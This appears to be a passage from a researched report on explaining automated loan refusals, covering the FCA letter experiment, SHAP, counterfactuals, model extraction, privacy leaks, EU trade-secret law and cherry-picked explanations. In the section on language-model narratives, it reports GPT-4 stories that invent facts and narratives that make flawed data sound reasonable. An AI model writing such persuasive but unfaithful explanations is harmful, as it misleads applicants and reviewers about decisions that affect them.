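| Refusal from wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
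| Refusal from one factor alone | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal that ignored relevant factors | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |

The letters made no significant difference when the decision was correct. Two of the three letters about the model's logic helped slightly more people notice wrong data. But all three made people much less likely to challenge a refusal based on poor logic, and seeing the decision rule made them even less likely to do so. Of those who saw the rule, 59% challenged the refusal that relied on one debt collection account, compared with 77% of the control group.

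Participants did not seem to notice that they were doing worse. In the control group, 62% thought they had enough information, compared with 74% to 78% in the other groups. This share was highest in the group that saw the decision rule, which also made the most mistakes. The share who felt confident about disagreeing with a decision was also higher in the other groups, at 76% to 78%, than in the control group, at 72%.

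This rise in confidence is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems. According to the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), the question asked how confident people would feel to disagree with a decision "if you thought it was wrong". Someone could reasonably feel ready to object to a bad decision and still fail to recognize one. The answers about having enough information are better evidence of a gap between how well informed people felt and how well they judged.

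Although the letters about the model's logic made participants worse at spotting bad logic, they helped with one important question. Participants saw a correct refusal and had to choose the change most likely to get the application accepted. In the control group, 67% chose correctly, compared with 83% to 85% in the other groups. Belton and colleagues treat this as a question about the importance of features, but it is also close to what a refused applicant wants to know.

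### Why more explanation led to worse judgement

Belton and colleagues suggest two hypotheses. The first is that a simple error is easier to see when there is less to read. In the case with wrong data, the control letter had six rows, while the letter about the factors used had only one, which contained the error. They point out that this advantage could disappear if the algorithm used more features, because the letter would be longer.

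Their other hypothesis is that information about the logic encourages people to check whether the algorithm followed its rule rather than whether the rule was any good. The results for the decision rule fit this well. Adding the rule to an otherwise identical letter lowered the share of correct judgements from 71% to 59% when the algorithm had relied on one factor, and from 36% to 31% when it had ignored relevant factors. But Belton and colleagues did not design the experiment to test either hypothesis.

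Another possible reason the control group did better is that its letter reminded them of a fact that made the refusal look absurd. Everyone saw the applicant's income of £180,000 in the profile, but only the control letter repeated it, next to an average of £43,166. If so, a lender could explain the logic without doing much harm, provided that it also listed the important facts the algorithm had not used, but none of the four letters did both.

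The letter with the decision rule was also incoherent. All the letters included an assurance that the tool "doesn't make decisions on its own", but the rule ended with an instruction to reject the application. This may be why only 34% of those who saw the rule correctly described the algorithm's role (flagging risky applications for manual review), compared with 46% of the control group. The rule also referred to having more than 0.5 debt collection accounts, which is a normal threshold in a decision tree but strange to read in a letter.

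### What the experiment cannot show

Every group received an explanation, because Belton and colleagues thought it would be uninformative to ask people to judge decisions they knew nothing about. The experiment therefore can't show whether any of the letters was better than none. The 82% is also less impressive than it sounds, since someone who accepted the approval and challenged every refusal would have been right about four of the five decisions, or 80%. The control group did not simply challenge every refusal, as 94% of them accepted the correct one, but that case was easy because the applicant had four debt collection accounts and had nearly exhausted their credit limit.

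Each kind of error appeared in only one application, and the right answer depended on the researchers' simplified prediction. The applicant with an income of £280,000 had also made a late payment, was using 80% of their credit limit and had paid off only 2% of what they owed. A sensible person might think it reasonable to refuse this applicant, which may be why even the control group did little better than chance.

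All four letters used plain language and simple tables, so the experiment did not test SHAP charts or technical terms. It also did not test counterfactual explanations. Because the applications were hypothetical, it can't show what people would do about their own refusals, when they know their finances better and have more to lose.

### Lay readers and SHAP charts

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) tested charts from SHAP, LIME and three other tools that explained biased loan models, in a series of studies with 818 non-experts. Participants answered questions with right answers, such as whether the model would approve a loan and which factors pushed it towards a refusal. They also rated their trust in the model and answered questions about whether it was fair.

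Charts that gave explicit values for each feature's contribution improved comprehension. Such design choices also improved people's ability to detect bias by about a fifth of a standard deviation. People who understood the biased models better tended to trust them less, largely because they noticed the bias. This is a benefit of explanation, but a lender that judged its charts by customers' trust in the model would count it as a failure. Kaufman and colleagues also raised trust by changing the design so that people noticed less bias, although the model was just as biased.

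A chart can be unsuitable to send to customers even if people can read some facts from it. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) studied what experts require from explanations under the EU's data protection law. Participants' reactions to a SHAP plot ranged from "somewhat useful" to "too difficult for me", and one usually understood written text better than plots. But some thought that the plot would at least show customers where to inquire further, and that customers could contest a decision without understanding the explanation. This is a low standard, but it matters to a customer who needs only one doubtful entry to start a complaint.

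### Plain counterfactuals

The bank could avoid most of the difficulties in Ana's table by writing: "We refused your application for $12,000. With the same income and payment record, we would have lent you $10,000." Ana doesn't need to know about baselines, signs or points to understand this, and she can act on it.

However, people don't always find counterfactuals easy to understand. In a 2025 study of loan decisions, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, people given counterfactuals understood their explanations significantly less well than people given feature-based explanations. They also understood the AI's information less well than people given no explanation of it. Six participants nevertheless called counterfactuals helpful and easy to read, while 11 praised explanations that used similar applications as examples. The participants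 were evaluating other people's loan applications. Knowing what would have reversed a decision may be very useful to the applicant but of little help to someone judging whether the applicant is a good risk.

Applicants may also reject a counterfactual that they understand perfectly well. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), people often turned down suggestions that required a larger change to a feature than they found acceptable. The researchers then set out to test whether people prefer the option with the smallest weighted change, where the weights depend on the person. In a simple form, the difficulty of moving from details *x* to details *x′* is

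$$\sum_i w_i\,|x'_i-x_i|$$

where *w*ᵢ is how hard this person finds it to change feature *i* by one unit. Ana can add $200 to her monthly income or take $2,000 off her loan. She should prefer the smaller loan if an extra dollar of monthly income is more than ten times as hard for her as borrowing a dollar less. But if she needs at least $11,000 for a car, a loan of $10,000 is no use to her, whatever the weights. The bank doesn't know this, so it should give her both options.

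A counterfactual also doesn't help an applicant detect wrong data unless the letter includes the data. If the bank had recorded Ana's income as $1,800, the letter about a $10,000 loan would still describe the model accurately, and she would have no reason to suspect a mistake. A short list of the facts the bank held would solve this, and the FCA's control group results suggest it could also help her notice poor logic. The combination seems promising, but neither the FCA experiment nor these studies of counterfactuals tested it.

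### Narratives written by language models

Martens, Hinns and colleagues gave 68 lay readers a series of credit decisions, some with a narrative by GPT-4 and some with a SHAP plot.

| Task | Correct with narrative | Correct with SHAP plot |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Predict the effect of changing two features | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |
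| Decide whether to lend (agreement with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The summary task, which showed a 50-point gain, favoured the narratives because the researchers had instructed GPT-4 to end each one with a summary, so readers could look for the option that resembled it. Each question also concerned a different applicant, so some of the differences may reflect how hard the individual cases were. The 16-point gain in predicting the effect of a change is more informative, because readers had to apply what they had learned. The difference on the matching task could easily be due to chance. The last task had no right answer, since a reader may have good reasons to disagree with the model.

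Narratives can introduce errors of their own. In the one about the rejected applicant with a good repayment record, the applicant lived in their own house, but the data showed that they rented. The instructions were to write a plausible, fluent story, which may encourage a language model to fill gaps. Five of the data scientists who reviewed such narratives objected that the stories went beyond the facts. Lay readers found the narratives convincing in 93.2% of cases, but a convincing narrative can still contain false statements.

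Some of these errors are easy to catch. *How good is my story?* (2024) describes a method in which a second language model extracts the factual content of a narrative, so that a program can compare it with the original SHAP table. A lender could check the applicant's details in the same way. But this only tests whether the narrative matches the table, so a narrative that passes will still be unfaithful or unstable if the SHAP values are.

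### Feeling informed and being informed

More recent studies suggest that people's own ratings are a poor test of narratives. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts, one about credit risk, with and without text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. On a five-point scale, the text raised people's ratings of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and their trust from 3.76 to 4.01. The ratings rose most among people who seldom used explanation tools. But Truss and colleagues did not test whether anyone understood the charts better.

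Their sample was also unusual, since 59% reported using explanation tools at least weekly. And some of the text may have worked as advertising, because the language model was instructed to mention improvements in accuracy where available. People who saw the text for a circuit board inspection therefore read that such heatmaps had raised defect detection from 82% to 93%. This could easily make people trust a prediction more without understanding it any better.

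Kaufman and colleagues found that better performance on comprehension questions went with less trust in biased models, whereas Truss and colleagues found that a stronger feeling of understanding went with more trust. The two results are compatible, because a person can feel better informed without noticing what is wrong with a model.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether narratives improve readers' performance on tasks involving forecasts of household electricity use, with language models rather than people as the readers. In four experiments, the narratives made no clear difference to accuracy. In the fifth, the researchers distorted the data behind some forecasts and asked the readers to identify the unreliable ones. The readers caught 30% without narratives and only 15% with them. The narratives described the SHAP values faithfully, but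 made forecasts from absurd data sound reasonable.

Lukassen and colleagues also gave readers a narrative about the wrong week. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. They conclude that the mere presence of text raises confidence. This is plausible, but the increase from the wrong narrative narrowly missed statistical significance, and language models may not react as people do. The experiments justify running the same tests on applicants but can't replace them.

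### Testing letters on readers

Belton and colleagues note that UK rules require financial firms to test their communications with consumers where appropriate. To test a refusal letter, the bank could give lay readers Ana's details and ask which change would get her the loan. It could also plant a wrong income in some letters and an unreasonable rule in others, and count how many readers objected. It would need both kinds of error because, in the FCA results, a letter that helped people find wrong data also made them worse at spotting poor logic.

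The bank would learn very little by asking readers whether they found the letter helpful. In the FCA experiment, more than 90% of every group called the information helpful, including the group that saw the decision rule and missed the most errors.

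## Explanations that disclose thresholds, models or personal data

The most useful letter the bank could send Ana also reveals part of its model. "If your income were $3,000, you would have been approved" shows her that $3,000 is enough for someone with no late payments who wants $12,000. If the bank always names the smallest change that would get an applicant approved, she also knows that $2,999 is not enough, which means an income band starts at exactly $3,000.

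Martens and colleagues first called that edge a "decision threshold" and later corrected the term. The edge is only a detail of how the bank measures applicants. The bank has more reason to protect its pass mark, which reflects how much risk it is willing to take. Letters like Ana's could not reveal the pass mark exactly, however many people compared them, because her bank's scores can only be 20, 40, 60 or 80. Every pass mark from 41 to 60 would lead to the same decisions and letters.

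### What several letters reveal together

A competitor can copy the bank's decisions without knowing the pass mark. Suppose Ana compares her letter with those of two other refused applicants, and each letter lists every change that would have been enough on its own to get the applicant approved.

| Applicant | Income | Payment record | Loan | Would have been approved with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $2,800 | No late payments | $12,000 | Income of $3,000, or loan of $10,000 |
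| Ben | $4,000 | Late payments | $15,000 | No late payments, or loan of $10,000 |
| Eva | $2,500 | Late payments | $8,000 | Income of $3,000, or no late payments |

Each of them has one favourable feature and needed two. Together, the three letters let anyone predict the bank's decision on every possible applicant, provided they know that the bank uses only these three features, with one cut-off each, and that a better value never hurts.

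SHAP values reveal how many more points one band is worth than another, but not where the bands begin. Ana's income counts −10, and the income of someone who earns more than $3,000 counts +10, so their two SHAP tables show that the higher band is worth 20 points more. Counterfactual letters reveal only the edges of the bands, so a person who collected both kinds of explanation could rebuild most of the bank's table.

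An applicant normally sees only one letter, but a loan broker, comparison website or consumer group may see hundreds. Bauer and colleagues point out that credit scoring firms know anything they tell a customer is unlikely to stay confidential for long, and that this may influence how they design their systems.

### Gaming a rule and meeting it

Lenders often defend secrecy by saying that people would game a rule they knew. Martens and colleagues give the example of a credit card company that explains it flagged a payment because the amount was round, such as $500.00, or because the payment came from China within 10 hours of a purchase in a US shop. Fraudsters then avoid round amounts, space out their transactions and hide their location. Round amounts were only a sign of fraud, and a theft of $497.13 costs the company about as much as one of $500.

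An applicant who follows the bank's advice and raises her income has not cheated, because she has more money to repay the loan. Nor has she cheated if she asks for $10,000 instead of $12,000, because she will owe less. She would be gaming the rule if she raised the income figure the bank uses without improving her ability to repay, for example by having her employer move part of her annual bonus into the months the bank looks at. Forging a payslip would be fraud, but the bank can deal with that by checking payslips, whether or not applicants know the cut-off.

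The difference affects the bank's losses. Suppose 5% of borrowers who earn at least $3,000 default, and 10% of those who earn slightly less do. If one in five people in the higher band only appears to earn that much, the band's default rate rises to 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 6%. If the same people had really raised their incomes, the rate would stay near 5%, provided income itself helps people repay. If income were only a proxy for something else, such as careful habits, even a real raise would make the model less accurate.

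Disclosure therefore does the least damage when a feature really affects repayment and the lender can check it. Income and loan size meet both conditions fairly well. The signs used to detect fraud usually don't, and fraudsters have a strong incentive to study the explanations. Secrecy is therefore much easier to justify in fraud detection than in Ana's case.

### Copying a model from its explanations

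A competitor could also use explanations to train an imitation of a lender's model. Researchers call this model extraction, and Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, were the first to try it with counterfactuals. For one of their three data sets, which covered about 30,000 Taiwanese credit card users, they trained a neural network to predict who would default. They then acted as an attacker who could use the network but not look inside it.

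The attacker submitted up to 1,000 people's details. For each person, the system returned a prediction and a counterfactual, a similar person with the opposite prediction. Each query therefore gave the attacker two labelled examples, one on either side of the boundary between predicted defaulters and everyone else. The attacker then trained a new network on these examples to copy the original. The table shows fidelity, the percentage of new cases in which the copy agreed with the original.

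| Data | 100 queries | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | Ordinary attack without explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default | 97% | 98% | 98–99% | 89% (4,948 queries) |
| Income | 89% | 92% | 94–95% | 81% (8,059 queries) |
| Reoffending | 87–89% | 90–91% | 92–94% | 71–85% (1,192 queries) |

These figures assume that the attacker has data like the lender's. On the income data, an attacker who knew only how each feature was distributed on its own still reached about 93% fidelity with 1,000 queries, and one who made up people at random reached about 85%. Fidelity also rose when the system returned several different counterfactuals for each person. Lenders therefore face a trade-off, because applicants benefit from having a choice of changes.

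The experiment shows that copying a model with counterfactuals is easy, but the comparison with the ordinary attack doesn't show how much harder copying would be without them. On the credit card data, the ordinary copy predicted real defaults with an accuracy of 77.9%, and about 78% of the accounts did not default. The copy had probably learned to predict "no default" for everyone, which would agree with the original whenever the original made that prediction. Counterfactuals avoid this problem because they supply equal numbers of examples of each prediction. But an attacker could also balance the examples without any explanations, for instance by giving the rarer prediction more weight.

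Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, make a similar objection to much of this research. After reviewing 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, they propose measuring

$$\Delta = M(\text{predictions and explanations}) - M(\text{predictions only})$$

where *M* is the attacker's success, and the attacker's method, background knowledge and number of queries stay the same. As an example of a cleaner comparison, they cite work by Yan and colleagues on copying image classifiers. Adding explanations raised the copy's accuracy by 1.25 percentage points on handwritten digits and by 9.25 points on a harder set of photographs. Explanations helped, but the amount depended heavily on the task.

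An attacker can easily send 250 queries to an online service, but 250 loan applications require 250 plausible identities and supporting documents. Banks send these letters only to people they refuse, whereas the attacker in the experiment received a counterfactual for every query. Online tools that tell people whether they would qualify for a loan are more exposed. Aïvodji and colleagues note that an attacker can spread a few hundred queries over several accounts, where they look much like normal use.

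### When an exact copy is possible

Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that an attacker can recover the entire decision boundary of a linear model exactly from a single counterfactual. Linear models are common in banking because they are easy to interpret.

Suppose a lender approves any loan of up to twice the applicant's monthly income. An applicant who earns $2,000 asks for $9,000 and is refused. The lender's software looks for the nearest approved case, measuring distance in a straight line with both features in thousands of dollars, and finds an income of $4,000 and a loan of $8,000. The shortest line to a straight boundary always meets it at a right angle, so the direction of the change gives the slope of the boundary. Here income went up by 2 and the loan went down by 1. The rule must therefore have the form

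$$2 \times \text{income} - 1 \times \text{loan} \ge b$$

The suggested case lies exactly on the boundary, so *b* = 2 × 4 − 8 = 0. The applicant has recovered the rule that a loan may not exceed twice the borrower's income.

The result depends on how the lender measures distance. If it adds up the sizes of the changes instead, the nearest approved case keeps the loan at $9,000 and raises the income to $4,500. This gives the applicant one point on the boundary but not its slope. Otto and colleagues show that an attacker then needs up to *p* + 1 well-chosen counterfactuals for a model with *p* features, or 21 for a model with 20. In this case, the letter that lists only one change is easier to read and also reveals less about the model.

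Decision trees and random forests are harder to copy, but Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, found a method that can reproduce them perfectly. It works by dividing up the possible applicants:

1. The attacker takes the middle of the range for every feature and asks for the nearest case with the opposite decision.
2. The features that changed show where the model has cut-offs, and the attacker splits the range at those points.
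3. The attacker repeats this within each part until no part contains an opposite decision.

With Ana's bank, the attacker might start with an applicant who has no late payments, earns $4,000 and wants to borrow $10,000. The bank approves this applicant. The nearest applicant it would refuse earns just under $3,000 and wants just over $10,000, so one query reveals both cut-offs.

Khouna and colleagues tested the method on five data sets, two of them about credit, and it needed far fewer queries than the best earlier method for making exact copies of decision trees. But it requires a service that always finds the nearest counterfactual and lets the attacker restrict the search to a chosen range. A bank that writes one letter to each refused applicant doesn't allow this, and Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CUTPURSE* that real explanation services rarely do.

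### Does withholding explanations protect the model?

Magara and colleagues studied an attack that uses SHAP or LIME instead of counterfactuals. The attacker starts with a few people's details, asks for explanations, changes the features that the explanations rank highest, and submits the altered versions. In November 2026 they reported that, across six data sets and five kinds of model, using the rankings had no systematic advantage over choosing features at random.

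The ranges in LIME's explanations were more useful. LIME divides continuous features into ranges, so an explanation might tell an applicant that her income is between $2,200 and $3,400. Trying the ends of these ranges as new values improved the copy's fidelity by up to 41 percentage points. But by default the ends are quartiles of the background data, which divide past applicants into four equal groups. They don't come from the lender's model, so an attacker with similar data can calculate nearly the same values.

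Magara and colleagues therefore built an attack that does not use the lender's explanations. It calculates its own ranges, tries varied applicants, and finds the boundary by searching between pairs of applicants who received opposite decisions. For models with continuous features, its fidelity was 7 percentage points higher than the original attack's with LIME's ranges and 16.3 points higher than the original attack's without them.

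A lender that stopped giving SHAP or LIME explanations would gain little protection from such an attacker. But the experiment favored the attacker, who knew what type of model was being copied, had data from the same source, and received exact probabilities instead of a yes or no. Lenders could easily withhold the probabilities, which applicants hardly need. The result also doesn't cover counterfactuals, which do reveal the model's cut-offs.

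### Personal data about other people and about the applicant

The bank produced the $3,000 income figure in Ana's letter by changing her own details, so the letter contains nobody else's data. Some software instead uses a real past applicant whom the bank approved as the example. If the bank told Ana that it had lent to a 34-year-old nurse in her town with an income of $3,100, she might recognize the nurse and learn what they earn. Martens and colleagues call this an explanation linkage attack, a term from 2023 work by Goethals, Sörensen and Martens.

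Explanations can also help an attacker find out whether a particular person was in the training data, which is called membership inference. For a lender's model, this could reveal that someone had borrowed from that lender. Models often fit the people they learned from slightly better than new people, so someone in the training data may be further from the decision boundary and need a larger change to get the opposite decision. A counterfactual explanation shows how large that change is, and the attacker guesses that people who need unusually large changes were in the training data.

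Pawelczyk and colleagues tried this on several data sets, including one on home equity loans. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the best attack on the home equity data correctly identified 5.13% of the people in the training data and wrongly flagged 1% of those who weren't in it. If half of the people checked were in the training data, about 84% of the flags would be correct, but if only one in ten were, about 36% would be. In several other tests on income and diabetes data, the attack did hardly better than guessing.

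Feature attributions can also reveal whether a record was in the model's training data. Shokri and colleagues found that the spread of an explanation's values could help an attacker work this out, especially when the explanation showed how sensitive the output was to tiny changes in each feature. The leak depended on the number of features and on how closely the model had fitted its training data. In *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026) treated a set of counterfactuals as if it were synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones. Attacks that other researchers had developed for synthetic data also worked on the counterfactuals.

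The person who receives an explanation may also be at risk. Suppose that someone sees Ana's SHAP values without her personal details. The −10 for income shows that she earns less than $3,000, and the +4 shows that she has no late payments. A linear model can give away exact figures, because each SHAP value is the feature's weight times its distance from the average:

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i) \quad\Rightarrow\quad x_i = \bar{x}_i + \frac{\phi_i}{w_i}$$

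If another lender gave one point per $100 of income and its average applicant earned $3,200, a SHAP value of −4 would mean an income of $2,800.

Toma and Kikuchi proved that a person's details can be recovered exactly from an explanation of a linear regression model. Luo and colleagues recovered approximate values from more complicated models, including ones on Google's and Microsoft's commercial services. An attacker submits made-up people's details to learn how details and explanations are related, then uses this to infer the details behind a stolen or forwarded explanation. Duddu and Boutet could infer race or sex from explanations even when the model did not use those attributes, because other features were correlated with them. Lenders should therefore protect a stored explanation as carefully as the application itself, even if they have removed the applicant's details.

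### What the defences cost

The usual remedy for linkage is k-anonymity. The bank gives a description that fits at least *k* people in its data instead of describing one real person. Suppose that, of the two past applicants most similar to Ana, one earned $2,900 and borrowed $9,000, the other earned $3,400 and borrowed $12,000, and neither had late payments. With *k* = 2, the bank could tell Ana that it approved people with incomes between $2,900 and $3,400 who wanted to borrow between $9,000 and $12,000.

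Both people got their loans, but the description also covers people who wouldn't. If Ana raised her income to $2,900 and asked for $12,000, she would fit the description and still get only 40 points. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) found this problem in experiments with *k* = 2. In most cases the method protected sensitive attributes better, but it greatly reduced the share of explanations that led to the desired decision. K-anonymity also doesn't hide anything that all *k* people have in common. If both past applicants were nurses with the same income, Ana would learn that income without knowing which of them was her neighbour.

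A bank can avoid most of this trouble by not using real people as counterfactuals. That doesn't stop membership inference, for which the strongest general defence is differential privacy. The idea is to add enough randomness that the result would be almost as likely without any one person's data. A procedure *M* is differentially private with parameter *ε* if

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

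for any two data sets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person, and any set of results *S*. With *ε* = 0.1, including Ana's record could make a given result at most about 11% more likely. Smaller values of *ε* give more protection but require more noise.

If a lender trains its model this way, every explanation it calculates from the model alone has the same protection. SHAP also needs background data from past applicants, which the lender would have to protect separately. The guarantee covers only people whose data went into the calculation. It wouldn't stop someone from working out Ana's income from her own SHAP values, or a competitor from copying the model.

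The noise makes models less accurate. Oksuz and colleagues report that in one study of image classifiers, practical settings reduced membership inference but could substantially damage both predictions and explanations. Private training may also move the decision boundary, which would make the changes a lender suggests harder for applicants to make. Some simpler defences seem to work better but lack private training's privacy guarantee. Another study of images limited extreme values in explanations, hid some values and added a little noise, which reduced membership leaks by 46.5% to 95% while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. These figures may not hold for credit data, where a single wrong number can make a letter useless.

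For example, suppose the bank tried to hide the edge of its income band by adding random noise, typically about $200 in either direction, to the $3,000 in letters like Ana's. About half of the letters would then give a figure that was too low, and an applicant who followed one of those would be refused again. The letters would also be unstable. And someone who collected 100 of them could average out most of the noise and estimate the true figure, typically to within about $20.

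It would be better to round up. "With an income of $3,500, you would have been approved" is true, stays the same every time and doesn't reveal the exact threshold. But Ana may spend months trying to earn an extra $500 a month that she doesn't need for approval. The bank could also give her an exact figure for the loan and leave out the income, but then it would be choosing which way of getting the loan to tell her about based on what it wants to keep secret.

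### Trade secrets and the right to an explanation

US law doesn't require lenders to reveal their cut-offs. The reason "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" can be enough in an adverse action notice if it is accurate. Ana would then know what counted against her but not how much income she would need. The European Union gives applicants a stronger claim to an explanation, and the Court of Justice had to decide how far trade secrets limit it.

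The Austrian consumer won case C-203/22 against Dun & Bradstreet Austria in February 2025. Bauer and colleagues report that the company did not clearly explain how it had arrived at her original score, although a later one showed very good credit standing. When she asked for more detail, the company relied on Austrian trade secret rules. The court held that a company can't defeat the right to an explanation simply by claiming a trade secret.

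Under the judgment, a company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides case by case how much the person may see. National law can't give trade secrets automatic priority. An independent body can therefore examine the model without making it public, although a consumer may have to file a complaint or a lawsuit first.

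How much a company must disclose is less clear. Bauer and colleagues think the right could in principle extend to a model's learned parameters, if these would help the person understand the result. That seems unlikely for a complex model, because the court also said that a complex formula would not be a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. Telling the consumer how a different income would have changed the result would be more useful and reveal much less about the model, but it would still disclose a cut-off like the one in Ana's letter.

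The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive also gives consumers the right to request a clear and comprehensible explanation of a creditworthiness assessment, including its logic and risks, when the lender uses automated processing of personal data. Neither this right nor the judgment settles whether a lender must give every applicant exact thresholds.

Lenders have a reasonable interest in stopping rivals from copying models that were expensive to develop. But Bauer and colleagues point out that secrecy also protects lenders from competition, because customers and rivals can't judge how good an opaque scoring system is. They propose an independent intermediary between consumers and scoring companies to produce explanations that people could trust. Because it would see many cases, the intermediary could also notice problems that can't be found in a single letter. It would have to guard its collection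 of explanations, however, because they would be ideal for copying a model.

### A credit bureau that publishes its rules

The new score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, is a practical test of what happens when a scoring company discloses its method. SCHUFA introduced it in March 2026 (Fiedler 2026, *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*). According to SCHUFA, the score runs from 100 to 999 points and uses twelve criteria, and consumers see the same score as companies. An online tool explains the formula, and SCHUFA says this lets people calculate their scores from their own data without any knowledge of statistics.

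SCHUFA had to simplify its scoring to make this possible. IamExpat's *SCHUFA score will be simplified and available online from 2026* reports a reduction from 250 criteria to 12. The remaining criteria include the age of a person's oldest credit card and whether payments have failed. A simpler score may distinguish less well between borrowers, which could cost lenders more than gaming does. If the new score predicts worse, the cause might be the missing criteria rather than the publication of the formula. To separate the two, SCHUFA would have to compare how well the new score predicted before and after people learned how it worked.

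Some of the criteria are hard to game. People can't change when they got a credit card, and avoiding failed payments is what lenders want them to do. But under the old score, according to the law firm PwC Legal, people who compared credit offers from several providers could lose points, a complaint the reform addresses. Anyone who knew about the old rule had a reason to stop comparing offers, which would have protected their score without making them more likely to repay a loan.

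Publishing the rules has not satisfied everyone. The consumer federation vzbv (2026) describes complaints from people whose ratings fell from very good or excellent to "good", "acceptable" or even "sufficient", although their finances and payment behaviour had not changed. One person in Bavaria called the drop neither transparent nor justified. The complaints don't show how common such drops were, but they do show that people can be able to calculate a score without understanding why a lower one is justified. In the FCA experiment, too, people who saw the decision rule became worse at spotting unreasonable refusals.

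The published formula also leaves out the score needed to get a loan, which is the number many applicants want most. SCHUFA calculates the applicant's score, but each lender sets its own minimum. A consumer can work out that she has 640 points and still not know whether that is enough.

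## Explanations that show only part of the evidence

A lender may tell an applicant less than it knows to protect trade secrets, but even a lender without secrets has to choose what to say. Ana's refusal has two counterfactual explanations, her income and the size of her loan. Carl earns $2,500, has late payments and wants to borrow $15,000, which gives him 20 points. Improving any two of these would take him to 60, so the bank has three counterfactual explanations to choose from. It could tell him about his income and payment record, his income and loan size, or his payment record and loan size.

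With more features, the number of explanations grows quickly. If an applicant has *n* unfavourable features that count equally and needs to improve *m* of them, there are

$$\binom{n}{m} = \frac{n!}{m!\,(n-m)!}$$

counterfactual explanations. For Carl this is 3. For someone with 20 unfavourable features who needs three improvements, it is 1,140. Nobody would read a letter with 1,140 suggestions, so the lender or its software has to pick a few.

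An explanation is cherry-picked when it leaves out evidence that contradicts it or that the lender would rather not show. Martens and colleagues give an example from outside lending. After an accident with a self-driving car, the manufacturer releases explanations that point to the state of the road and human error but don't mention that the car's brakes responded late. The road and the human error may have contributed, but the explanations mislead the public about who was responsible.

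### A true letter that misleads

Suppose the bank's table has a fourth row that gives men 10 extra points. Ana still has 40 points, but the extra 10 would have brought her to the pass mark of 50. Any one of three changes would now lead to approval: an income of $3,000, a loan of $10,000, or being a man. The bank writes to tell her about only the first two.

Both statements are true, and either change would get her the loan. But she will probably conclude that the bank would have refused anyone with her finances, even though it would have approved a man with the same income, payment record and loan request.

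Ten points can change the decision, even though each of the other features is worth 20, because a woman needs two favourable features to reach 50 and a man needs only one. If the three features are independent among the comparison applicants used so far, and favourable values are equally common among men and women, the bank approves 95% of men and 65% of women. It refuses 35 of every 100 women who apply, and it would have approved 30 of those 35 if they had been men.

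This letter would pass most of the checks described so far. Income and loan size did count against Ana, the bank would give the same two reasons every time, and she can understand them and act on them. The letter's only fault is that, like almost every explanation, it is incomplete.

The version in the catalogue is easier to spot, because the bank asks the woman for three changes when being a man alone would have been enough. If the bank had followed a rule of always giving the explanation with the fewest changes, it would have had to mention her sex. The rule wouldn't help Ana, because each of her three explanations involves only one change.

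One respectable reason for not mentioning Ana's sex is that she can't change it. Fernández-Loría and colleagues' search allows such features to be left out, which makes sense if the letter is meant as advice. But if the letter is also meant to help her judge whether the bank treated her fairly, her sex is the most important thing to mention. Software that looks only for changes an applicant can make will routinely leave out direct evidence of discrimination.

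### Brevity, secrecy and concealment

The catalogue defines cherry-picking to include omitting contradictory, sensitive and proprietary information, whatever the motive. Ana's bank might leave out her sex for brevity, listing only the two largest shortfalls. If half of the comparison applicants are men, SHAP gives her −10 for income, −10 for loan size and −5 for sex, so sex comes third. The bank might also consider the extra row a trade secret, or it might want to hide that it breaks the law. The letter would be the same in all three cases, so a reader couldn't tell the motive.

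The bank's response to questions would show why it left something out. If it did so for brevity, it can supply the missing reason when Ana asks. If it is protecting a trade secret, it can refuse her and still show the table to a court or data protection authority, as the Court of Justice required in the Dun & Bradstreet case. If it is concealing discrimination, it has a reason to keep the table from the regulator as well as from Ana.

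Under the definition, a lender also seems to be at fault whatever it does about trade secrets. If the bank gives Ana the exact edge of its income band, the explanation is revealing, and if it withholds the figure, the explanation is cherry-picked. It would be more useful to ask whether the missing fact would change what the reader concludes or does. Leaving out Ana's sex misleads her about why the bank refused her. Telling her that $3,500 would be enough, when the edge is $3,000, may delay her but doesn't mislead her about the reason for the refusal.

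This test doesn't depend on the motive, because an innocent omission can mislead Ana as badly as a deliberate one. But deliberate omission is a real danger. Martens and colleagues warn that providers can manipulate people by choosing among valid explanations, while still claiming to be technically correct.

### How much explanations of one decision differ

A lender has more room to choose if the available explanations differ a lot. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six attribution methods on four data sets, one of them about credit. One of their measures is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common:

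$$\frac{|T_k(A) \cap T_k(B)|}{k}$$

where *T*ₖ(*A*) is the set of the *k* most important features in explanation *A*. It is 1 if both explanations pick out the same features and 0 if they have none in common. Krishna and colleagues found that the methods often disagreed, and that data scientists often settled the disagreement with ad hoc rules of thumb.

*Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (Brughmans, Melis and Martens, 2024) compared 12 methods for generating counterfactuals on 40 data sets. It also found high levels of disagreement, based on more than 192,000 explanations.

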